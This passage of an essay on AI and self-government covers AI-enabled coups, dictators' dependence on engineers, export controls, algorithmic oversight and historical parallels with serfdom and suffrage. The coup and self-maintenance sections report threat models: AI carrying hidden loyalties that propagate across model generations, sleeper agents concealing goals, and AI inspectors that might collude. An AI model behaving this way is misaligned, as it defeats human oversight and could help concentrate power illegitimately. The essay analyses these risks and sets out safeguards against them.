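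Whether AI resembles oil depends partly on how easily its owners can move it. Von Knebel argues that people who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from democracy, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive them away. Owners of oilfields can't move them, so they resist giving poor people a vote. He suspects that AI wealth will also be hard to move, but Carvalho expects the reverse. An AI company could put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, so that little taxable profit remains where the customers live. Both could be right about different assets, since a company can't move a datacenter any more than an oil well but can easily transfer a model, which is a file. If Carvalho is right about the profits, the owners could tolerate democracy more easily, but only because elected governments could collect so little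 tax from them.

### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho's paper is an essay with no formal model, and he presents his scenario as a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome. He adds to the theory an account of what might happen once the elite no longer needs anybody. A feudal lord exploited his peasants, but he needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to them. A family that owns a car factory today needs workers and customers. Carvalho suggests that with advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots and have them grow its food and cotton on its own land. It would then sell nothing and employ nobody, so the government would have no transactions to tax. The money for a universal basic income would disappear, along with any reason for the elite to support one.

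If a few companies supply most of a country's cognitive work, their owners might be able to threaten to withdraw it, as a trade union once could threaten to strike. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI that anyone can run would remove much of this power. But he thinks the break between the elite and everyone else could still happen, because it depends on whether machines can replace people, not on how many companies sell the machines.

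People could also become less productive themselves. Carvalho gives the example of a student who reads that a Google DeepMind program has gone from beating half of the entrants in coding competitions to beating 85%, and decides not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the program will beat a larger share of the next generation even without improving. Firms then automate more, and students have even less reason to study. Total output might fall, in which case the growth that made concessions cheap in the earlier example would not happen.

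The scenario depends on the elite acting together. Politicians compete with each other, and a losing faction may look for allies among the public, whose votes still matter. The family with the robots also needs minerals, chips and somebody to defend the land, so it probably can't withdraw from society as completely as Carvalho imagines. His main remedy is to prevent power from concentrating. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a single person or company controls, as well as prices. Limiting such control was the original purpose of American antitrust law, whose author, Senator John Sherman, warned in 1890 against "a king over the production" of necessities.

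### Soldiers, police and officials

An elite that wants to cancel an election needs people to enforce the decision, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd with their relatives in it. Amodei expects AI to remove this limit on dictators. A ruler who needs only a hundred drone operators can choose each one for his lack of scruples, which he couldn't do with 100,000 soldiers.

Better surveillance doesn't remove this limit. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that after a regime finds its opponents, it must still send somebody to deal with them, and its henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. But the regime can also watch its henchmen. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes officials who work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate as quiet protectors of democracy, and warns that autocrats will use AI to find them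 unless democracies change their laws. An official under constant observation may keep his job but lose the power to refuse. Counting the soldiers and civil servants AI has replaced would therefore overstate how much leverage remains.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same reasoning to established democracies. It examines how one person or a small group could seize power with AI that surpasses top experts in strategy, weapons design and cyber operations.

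A head of state could fill the army and the ministries with AI systems loyal only to him. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen automatically, because there will be pressure to make such systems obey the law. But they imagine a government that buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority. The robots might then follow an illegal order from the president. They wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the remaining forces didn't intervene.

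The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty to himself. If AI also does the company's research, it could pass that loyalty on to each new generation of models without any employee noticing, until a model with that loyalty is running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves, which would let them plan and operate far better than anyone trying to stop them. This danger grows if one project gets far ahead of its competitors, and it doesn't depend on robots or on AI in government.

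All of this requires much better AI than existed when the report appeared in April 2025, and full replacement also requires robots. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. But such robots couldn't yet do everything a soldier does.

Forethought recommends several safeguards:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or with planting hidden loyalties.
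- Independent groups should check models for such loyalties, and the company's security should hold against its own senior executives.
- Several parties should have access to the best systems, so that no small group has them to itself.
- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

The authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on his way to power. They have more confidence in those he can't switch off alone, such as terms of service that a company enforces through the software itself. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was a first test. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael complained on television of being "dependent on this one provider". Anthropic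 had refused an order much as a scrupulous general might, but it was a supplier outside the chain of command. The same power lets a private company refuse an elected government for worse reasons.

The report offers these safeguards for democracies, and a dictatorship has nobody to enforce them. The dangers apply to both kinds of government. A dictator's rivals could plant a hidden loyalty in his AI army, so he has reason to worry about the people who build it.

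### The dictator's engineers

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, took up this worry in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. They begin by arguing that AI offers a dictator a way out of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in his subordinates. It could help him watch the ablest ones, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending, without relying on informants with their own interests. (China's Zero Trust system did something similar until the officials it watched resisted.) He could also replace his subordinates with software, which has no ambitions or family ties.

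Obedient AI would improve how a dictator's orders are carried out more than the orders themselves. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* lists Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's aggression against Kuwait among the disasters of dictatorship. It says such disasters typically happen where subordinates who know better have no chance to stop the decision. An AI adviser might have predicted these defeats, and the dictator might have believed it more readily than a frightened general. But an AI that always obeys can't stop an invasion either, and it may help a bad plan go further before the plan fails.

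Gunitsky and Schneier object mainly that somebody has to build, repair and retrain the systems. The ruler can't judge this work himself, so he comes to depend on a few engineers instead of thousands of officials. The two writers call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected the Roman emperors and once auctioned off the empire. The engineers decide which threats the software flags and what the ruler sees. If a rival marched on the capital, they could help him just by delaying the alerts for some hours. Rulers already treat such people carefully. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

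A dictator can limit the danger by paying a few hundred engineers very well and having competing teams inspect each other's work. A small group is easier to watch, though it can also conspire more easily.

Even a successful conspiracy might not help the public. The Praetorian Guard removed emperors, but Rome remained an empire. Conscripts sometimes refuse to shoot protesters because they come from the same communities. Well-paid engineers who never see the protesters have less reason to side with them and more to gain from installing a new ruler. The engineers' power makes an individual dictator less secure, but it doesn't restore the public's leverage.

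### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI, so the people they rely on to run it may be foreigners. The United Arab Emirates, which plans to hand much of its government's work to AI, will have the American companies OpenAI and Oracle run its large datacenter in Abu Dhabi. Foreign engineers appeal to a ruler because, like the foreign soldiers Gulf monarchies have long employed, they have no family ties to rival factions. But they have their own government, and Gunitsky has pointed to the events of June 2026 as a sign of what that government can do.

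On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Associated Press, in a report published by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Earlier controls had covered chips and the equipment behind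 AI, not the use of AI itself.

The government issued the order because it feared that users could bypass the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding flaws in software, not because of concerns about dictators governing by AI. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

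The episode proves that a foreign ministry that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, without warning and through no fault of its own. It doesn't show that a regime would fall as a result. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and a careful ruler would keep a second supplier. He could also download an open model and run it on his own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. Carvalho thinks models like DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released openly in January 2025, make it more likely that every country can have its own AI at low cost. A ruler doesn't need the best model to read camera footage or draft letters. He needs it far more if he has to defend himself against somebody who has it, and then he depends on the few countries that can supply it.

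### If AI maintains itself

Gunitsky and Schneier's objection assumes that AI needs human engineers. If AI learned to repair and retrain itself, the ruler could dismiss them. But he would first need to know that the AI was loyal, and he could check that no better than he could check the engineers' work. If the engineers had planted a hidden loyalty, it could persist after they left, because each generation of AI would build the next. The ruler would then still depend on the engineers he had dismissed.

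The ruler could ask a different AI to inspect the first. This helps if a separate team built the second AI, ideally in another country and from different data, because the two are then less likely to share a hidden behavior. But he has to trust that the inspector is honest and that the two systems aren't cooperating. He also has to choose the inspector while there are still people around who understand such systems, because afterward he can only compare one AI's reports with another's.

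A ruler would depend on other people for hardware longer than for software. Chips wear out, and few countries can make advanced ones, so even an AI that rewrites its own software perfectly needs a factory that somebody else may control. A government with both chip factories and robots to run them could escape this dependence. The United States and China are the most likely to do this, and a small dictatorship that rents its AI probably never will. Self-maintaining AI would therefore free the strongest states first and leave most other autocracies dependent on them.

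The outcome for ordinary people is much the same whether the ruler controls the AI, the engineers control it through him, or it controls itself, because no one needs their work or obedience in any of these cases. To keep any hold over the government, they have to secure it while the government still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers. People who can still go on strike can more easily defend the vote, the courts and a share in the ownership of AI.

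## The theory that human oversight of public decisions becomes obsolete

Elections and courts protect people only as long as ministers, officials and judges control the decisions issued in their names. These office-holders could lose that control even in a country with honest elections, no would-be dictator and police who leave dissidents alone. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, fears a different danger, that AI will become a means of "endless tyranny" in which software reads people's conversations and sends the police before anyone can organise.

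Human oversight can break down in four ways:

- AI may act too fast for anyone to check it. If software disconnects part of a power grid within a second to prevent a blackout, the engineer on duty can only read about it afterwards.
- It may make too many decisions. An official could check any one tax assessment but not all of them.
- It may reason in ways people can't follow, so that even an official with plenty of time can't tell whether the answer is right.
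- It may decide so well that overruling it looks irresponsible. The official can still read the file and reject the decision, but he has learned that he is usually the one who is wrong.

Speed is the easiest of these problems to solve, because few public decisions are urgent. A computer may recalculate a pension in a second, but the ministry can wait a week before it stops the old payment. When waiting is dangerous, as in missile defence, people can only set limits on the system in advance. The other problems arise in ordinary administration, and software that a government bought to save money can cause them.

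### Checking 960 cases out of 100,000

Suppose an agency's AI decides 100,000 benefit claims a day and 20 officials review its work. If each review takes ten minutes, one official can check 48 cases in an eight-hour day and the team can check 960, just under 1% of the total. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 1,000 errors a day, and officials who pick cases at random will find about ten of them. The agency would need 2,084 reviewers to check everything. Software that flags doubtful cases would help, but even if a flagged case were ten times as likely to be wrong as the average case, the team would find 96 errors a day and miss 904.

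The officials can do much better if they stop trying to catch errors one by one. A random sample of 960 cases is about the size of an opinion poll, and it measures the error rate with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 960) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points either way. After a week of five working days, the margin is below 0.3 points. If a software update doubled the error rate to 2%, the team would notice within days, and the agency could withdraw the update. That would prevent 1,000 errors a day, a hundred times as many as the officials could have corrected by hand. Oversight can therefore move from single cases to whole systems, much as a food inspector tests batches and doesn't taste every tin.

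But an average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 daily errors fall on 500 seasonal fishery workers, so the system gets half of their claims wrong. A day's sample contains about five of these workers, and the overall error rate looks normal. Within a month the officials will have seen nearly a hundred of these workers' claims. They will still notice the pattern only if someone thinks to sort the files by occupation, although the workers could have told them about the errors on the first day.

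Accurate statistics also don't help a woman who has wrongly lost her carer's allowance. There is a 1% chance that an official will look at her file. If the agency fixes the fault next month, the fix will help later applicants, but it will help her only if the agency reopens old cases. She has also lost the chance to explain herself to someone. In *Algorithms for the People*, Simons (2023) warns that prediction tools reduce the opportunities for judgment and empathy. An official who talked to her might have learned that her mother lives with her and her sister in turn, an arrangement the form had no box for.

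A right of appeal would restore some of this with a manageable number of staff. If half of the 1,000 people wronged each day appeal, along with 2,000 whom the AI refused correctly, the agency needs 53 reviewers. But people can appeal only if they learn of the decision and can find out the reasons for it.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they correct seven in ten wrong decisions but also overturn 1% of the right ones. Among 960 random cases, they would correct about seven errors and overturn nine or ten right decisions, so claimants would be better off on average if reviewers could not overrule the machine. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) conclude more generally in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that once AI does better than officials on scale, cost and quality, good governance "would essentially demand widespread automation".

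An official also has a personal reason to defer to the system. If he overrules it and harm follows, he must explain his decision, but if he defers, he can blame the software. Experiments are needed to establish how often people actually defer. Human review is most useful when the reviewer adds information the system didn't have, for instance by telephoning the applicant. A second opinion on the same file becomes less useful as the AI improves.

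### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) made the best-known argument that people's inability to follow such systems is a political problem as well as a technical one. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions, not one in which computers seize power. His main concern isn't privacy, which had received most of the attention.

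He adapted his argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who had examined the case for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. That case starts from the claim that some political outcomes are better than others, however people arrive at them. Some people are better at recognising those outcomes, so a government seems more likely to be legitimate if they make the decisions. Estlund accepts that some people know more but denies that this entitles them to rule. A government that forces people to do things must be able to justify itself with reasons that they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts:

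1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and comprehension.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

His example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room and records its barcode. The workers understand that this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the computer directs them.

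Danaher argues that a taxpayer whom software selects for an audit should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind her selection. He thinks it isn't enough for her to know that the software looks for people who are likely to be cheating, because the state is using force against her and must respect her as an equal. He doesn't ask that everyone understand the details. But how much understanding is enough remains vague, so it is unclear what the argument requires in practice.

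Its second step is a prediction, and better design could make it false. Danaher gives three reasons why this will be hard. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret. Machine learning systems work out their own rules, which their programmers often can't explain. And each program runs on top of many others, so no single program accounts for the result. A parliament could end much of the secrecy by law, but progress on the other two problems depends on research. Bullock and colleagues describe attempts to trace which parts of a neural network produce an output, and to have models write out their reasoning step by step. Nobody yet knows how faithfully the written steps reflect what the model is doing.

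Danaher doesn't want to dismantle these systems, which can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and might, if carefully designed, be less prejudiced than police officers. But he doubts that the obvious remedies will preserve participation. European law has for decades given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. But a human reviewer can't review a system that nobody can understand. If only specialists can understand it, power passes to them, which brings back Estlund's problem.

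A personal AI that explains the government's AI would depend on whoever built it, and its owner might simply obey it. In chess teams that paired a person with a computer, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often.

The objection about specialists proves less than Danaher suggests. Courts already rely on experts they can't fully follow, and they cope partly by hearing experts from both sides. Danaher calls such deference a compromise that people should overcome if they can, but a claimant with her own independent expert is still much better off than one who faces the agency's expert without one.

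*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies more directly that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the obligations owed to them. By that standard, an unintelligible program that schedules road repairs might be acceptable, while one that refuses benefits and leaves people with no grounds for appeal would not be. This narrows the threat, but many of the decisions that matter most to the people they affect still fall under it.

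### Gradual disempowerment

Danaher's argument is about how a government makes decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to society as a whole. They think that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people, which gives people leverage. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The US economy, like every modern economy so far, consists mostly of people making things for other people.

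Losses in one system then cause losses in the others. A company that insists on human approval for every decision falls behind a competitor that lets AI decide. Companies that rely more on AI grow rich and spend some of the money on advertising and on lobbying for lighter rules, as tobacco companies did for decades. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI find it natural to let AI decide more. Once the government collects much of its revenue from AI companies, it has less reason to restrain them or to listen to anyone else, and the companies grow further.

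Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. A state that pays an income to people who have lost their jobs to AI gains power over them, and a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In the relative case, people may be richer and safer than today, and they still vote. But politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People need more AI to inspect the AI, because the work is "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". In the absolute case, people can no longer get the land, energy or food they need. People have already lost self-governance in the relative case, even though economic statistics and election turnout might look excellent.

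The argument includes no measure of how strong its mechanisms are, and their strength surely varies. A trading firm that waits for human approval can lose money to its rivals within seconds. A Danish benefits agency is under less pressure to be fast, because its claimants don't leave for a quicker Swedish one. It automates to save money, and parliament can decide to pay for human oversight instead. Armies face a pressure more like the trading firm's, so oversight may disappear from defence long before it disappears from pensions.

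*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. But AI needs power stations, chip factories and political permission. If people lose their jobs faster than their votes lose their effect, they may elect a government that stops the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies' influence over politics and opinion to make this difficult, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence. They propose ways to detect it, such as measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. If those figures rose while governments still regularly overruled the AI companies, the feedback would be weaker than they fear.

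### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues think self-government could fail in two opposite ways. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. Free societies stay in the corridor when the state and society are both strong and each holds the other in check. If the state gets too strong, it becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. If it gets too weak to keep order or provide services, it becomes an "absent Leviathan". *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models (2026)* gives China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as despotic cases, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent one.

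AI strengthens the state by letting it monitor more and enforce more. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody fully enforces them. American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but rarely punished. Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same from human drivers, and in 2022 the regulator had the software recalled because every rolling stop was now on record. A government that enforced laws this strictly against people would be oppressive even if it passed no new ones.

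The same technology helps people hide from the state. They could use AI to invent identities or to build financial structures too complex for any tax inspector to work out, and billions of AI agents acting for their owners could generate more activity than regulators can review. A government that can't collect taxes can't carry out what the voters chose, however willing it is, so self-governance fails. Both things could happen in one country, with the tax office seeing all of a nurse's electronically paid salary but almost nothing of the finances of a company with enough AI lawyers.

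Bullock and colleagues expect most government officials to become supervisors of AI agents. A whole agency might become a single system that copies itself as the work requires. Very few people would direct that system unless its designers deliberately spread control, and Bullock and colleagues consider such concentration incompatible with the institutions of a free society. But they are more hopeful than Kulveit's group, because they think AI could carry out a legislature's instructions more faithfully than officials do and make auditing much easier. The corridor model helps show that a weaker state isn't automatically a freer one, but a government can't use it to measure how close it is to either edge.

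### Would better decisions justify AI rule?

Suppose that AI really did govern better. Whether people should then let it depends on why they wanted democracy in the first place.

Some philosophers defend democracy largely because it gets good results. Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group of people can find better answers than a few experts, because its members see different parts of a problem. An AI that got better results than democracy would weaken this defense. Landemore's argument still gives some reason to reject government by a single AI model, since a million copies of it would share the same blind spots, but it is weaker against many different AI systems that argue with each other.

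The claim that open societies correct errors better is also about results. Anyone who condemns dictatorship only for this reason would have to accept government by AI if AI corrected errors better than open societies do.

However, calling one decision "better" than another requires an agreed measure. Engineers can agree that one bridge design is stronger than another, but no such measure settles whether a country should have lower taxes or shorter hospital queues. If voters disagree about what counts as a good result, a machine can't settle the disagreement by delivering more of what one side wants.

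Other philosophers value democracy for the way it treats people. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing, a society can show its members that it treats them as equals only if each has an equal say. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, similarly sees an intrinsic advantage in democracy because it gives every participant at least minimal ownership of common undertakings. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) applies this ideal to AGI, arguing that if all should "stand as equals and govern together", the few firms building it shouldn't decide on everyone's behalf whether to create it.

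Philip Pettit bases his defence of democracy on freedom as non-domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Citizens who can't stop the AI that governs them are in the slave's position, however well it governs, and their master is either the AI or whoever can retrain it.

On these views, better decisions don't weaken the case for democracy, but the views face difficulties. An AI that ruled everybody would place no person above another, so it might seem to satisfy equality. Christiano would have to answer that an equal say requires having some say, which equally powerless people lack. It is also unclear whether a machine with no will of its own can dominate anyone. If it can't, Pettit's objection applies only where a person controls the machine.

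Neither view requires people to make every decision themselves. Democracies already leave interest rates to central banks and verdicts to judges, and a parliament can change the law if it dislikes the results. An agency could let AI decide benefit claims on the same terms, but only if the parliament could still give the work back to people. Once the agency has dismissed its caseworkers and nobody remembers how to do the job, a vote to switch off the AI would also stop the payments.

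In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that for AI systems to have authority, power must be used for good ends, held by the right people, and exercised by proper procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to establish that these conditions are met, so those who govern with AI have to explain their decisions to the public, not only to the person affected. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires every claimant to check the system alone, since a journalist or researcher could examine it for everyone else. It still rules out a system that nobody can explain, however good the results.

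### AI that advises, represents or finds the means

The mildest way to keep people in charge is to let AI advise while ministers decide. This works only while ministers sometimes reject the advice for reasons they can defend, because a minister who always accepts it is just signing off on what the AI recommends.

AI could also represent citizens. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", models of individual voters that could express their preferences on far more questions than they have time to study. They consider it reasonable to use a twin as a proxy if it predicts its owner's preferences correctly in 99% of cases. In a close referendum with 10 million voters, random mistakes in the remaining 1% would largely cancel out. But if the twins all run on the same model and its errors all favour "yes", 100,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 200,000. A proposal that should have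 lost by 150,000 votes would pass. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their votes lose the chance to take part in a shared undertaking, however accurate their twins are.

A more ambitious proposal is to let people set the goals and have AI work out how to reach them. Christiano suggested a similar division between citizens and experts in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). It also matches how democracy is supposed to work, with voters setting the direction through elections and officials working out the details.

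But much of politics is about how to reach a goal. Suppose voters want a third fewer deaths on the roads, with as little burden on people as possible. AI could recommend lower speed limits in the countryside, a ban on drivers over 80 or a camera in every car. These measures would all serve the goal, but they would take time from commuters, independence from old people and privacy from everyone. To find the least burdensome plan, the system must decide how much weight to give an old man's loss of his driving licence, which the voters never specified. They may not have known themselves until they saw the plan.

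AI could instead present several plans and let parliament choose. But selecting which plans to present gives power over the outcome, and Bullock and colleagues expect that an AGI could also set the agenda. The opposition would need its own AI, preferably from another supplier, to propose plans that the government's system left out.

Botvinick (2026) puts more weight on citizens in *AI and Political Freedom*, a book published in October. Matthew Botvinick is a neuroscientist and AI researcher at Yale Law School and Anthropic. The dangers he describes mostly involve human politicians: mass unemployment makes voters receptive to authoritarian appeals, security crises give governments an excuse to abuse emergency powers, and intelligence agencies use AI for politicised surveillance. He proposes strengthening existing institutions and eventually building richer, more engaging ways for citizens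 to take part.

Risse recounts that ancient Athens chose a council of 500 citizens by lot each year to run its daily business, and Landemore has argued that modern democracies relied too much on elected representatives and could have made more use of small groups of citizens. Such groups couldn't check 100,000 decisions a day, but they could examine the systems that make them. If every adult in a country with 50 million adults served on a panel of 100 people for one week every 50 years, there would be 10,000 panels a year, probably enough to examine every important public AI system repeatedly. The panels would have enough time, but they would lack expertise, so they would need money to hire experts who don't work for the agency. They would also need the legal power to suspend a system that those experts can't explain.

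## What industrialisation did to serfdom, monarchy and the vote

Optimists and pessimists about AI both appeal to the industrial revolution. Amodei says it made feudalism unworkable. Writers who fear for self-governance say industrialisation gave ordinary workers and soldiers the leverage that won them the vote, and that AI could take this leverage away. Both accounts depend on dates and causes that historians and economists can check.

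### Serfdom ended before the factories came

A serf could not leave the land without his lord's permission and owed him labour or dues. In England serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500, more than 250 years before the first water-powered cotton mills. Most French peasants were also free long before the revolution of 1789 abolished their lords' remaining rights. East of the river Elbe, lords in Prussia, Poland, Bohemia and Russia took more control over their peasants during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

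Prussia announced the end of serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon had destroyed its army. In the Habsburg lands, peasants owed their lords labour until the revolution of 1848. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War, but large-scale industry arrived there mainly in the 1890s. Domestic industrialisation therefore can't explain most of these abolitions. Early industry could even use serf labour, as the Urals ironworks did in the eighteenth century.

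Industry abroad mattered more. Russia lost the Crimean War to Britain and France, which had steamships and better rifles. Its military reformers wanted an army that trained men for a few years and then sent them home as reservists. But a serf who joined the army became free, so such an army would have emptied the estates of serfs.

Lords lost power when serfdom ended, but rulers often didn't. The tsars governed without an elected parliament for 45 years after abolishing serfdom and fell only in 1917, after which Russia became a different dictatorship. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) notes that in Estonia, then a Russian province, the Baltic-German elite remained powerful after serfdom ended in 1816–19. French kings had already strengthened themselves by taking private armies away from the nobility. If AI caused present-day governments to lose power as feudal lords did, a more centralised state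 might gain it.

### Why scarce labour freed some peasants and bound others

Most labour transactions in history involved a threat of force, according to the University of Warwick magazine *Advantage* (2018). In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Domar (1969) tried to explain when landowners gain from such threats.

Suppose a peasant can grow 100 sacks of rye a year on empty land and needs 50 to live. A landowner who wants to hire him must offer at least 100, which leaves no profit. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can give him 50 and keep the other 50. If the population then grows until land is so scarce that an extra worker adds only 50 sacks, a free labourer will accept 50, and the landowner no longer needs the law to keep wages that low.

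Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but few people could live there on rent alone. Russia had free peasants until about 1550 and serfs a century later. Between 1492 and 1595 Moscow spent 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it paid many of its soldiers in land because it couldn't raise enough in taxes. The conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants moved there, leaving the soldiers' estates with too few workers. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

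The plague of 1348 created the same shortage in England, yet English peasants became freer. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* cites this as evidence against Domar's hypothesis. Domar had raised the problem himself and looked for a political explanation. The plague probably killed more peasants on some estates than on others, so the lords who had lost the most wanted peasants to be free to move to their estates. When landowners disagree, they can't easily get a government to bind all peasants to the land. In Russia the great magnates also favoured free movement, because they could lure peasants away from poorer landowners, but Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars after him had broken their power.

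Domar also considered whether English lords had switched to sheep, which need fewer workers. He gave up that explanation because exports of English wool, raw and in cloth, fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400.

His appeal to politics fits both countries, but it means the theory can't predict what a labour shortage will do. A shortage lets workers ask for more and gives their masters a stronger reason to stop them. Citizen leverage has the same weakness, since a ruler who badly needs people's work may respond with force.

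New technology can also push either way. In Domar's model an owner frees his serfs only if

extra output from free labour > extra cost of free labour.

If a free worker produces 120 sacks and earns 80, while a serf produces 100 and needs 50 for upkeep, the owner is left with 40 sacks from the free worker and 50 from the serf. He therefore keeps the serf, even though the country would produce more without serfdom. Better tools may widen the gap in output, but they may also raise wages. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, made American slavery much more profitable.

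In this model, forced labour ends most reliably when workers become so plentiful that owning them is pointless. They then become free "provided they stay poor", as Domar put it. AI that did most of the work would likewise give rulers little reason to force people to work. People would be free in that sense, but this freedom would give them no say in government.

### Fire in the English countryside

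In Britain the vote did spread along with the factories, although the process took 86 years.

| Reform | Main groups that gained the vote | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Better-off householders in towns and larger tenant farmers | Riots, mass meetings and petitions |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | Demonstrations, and competition between the parties |
| 1884 | Many farm labourers and miners | Protests that Radical and Liberal leaders helped organise |
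| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 | The First World War |

Historians disagree about how much each kind of pressure mattered. Party competition is easiest to see in 1867, when a Conservative minority government passed a wider reform than the Liberal bill the party had helped to defeat a year earlier. Fear of revolt is harder to measure because politicians rarely record it.

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests this for the first reform. In the Swing riots, between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers, mainly in protest against poverty and machines. The riots peaked between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs and Radicals supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

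Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats in the 1831 election by 0.47 percentage points, after accounting for how the constituency had voted in 1826. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect.

The number of riots near a constituency didn't predict how it had voted in 1830, before most of them happened. This is evidence against the possibility that labourers rioted more in places that were already turning towards reform. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used the number of days it took to walk from there to each constituency to isolate differences in rioting that had nothing to do with local politics. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave estimates two to five times as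 large.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and Aidt and Franck's lowest estimate attributes about half of that rise to the riots. However, an average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points each, they would explain about 4.5 points, or a third of the rise. On Aidt and Franck's larger estimates, the riots could explain all of it.

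*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines an earlier stage, the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Rural riots near an MP's constituency made no difference to his vote. Urban riots had some influence, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more, and some MPs supported the bill because they or their areas stood to gain from it. Because the majority was only one, any of these influences could have decided the result.

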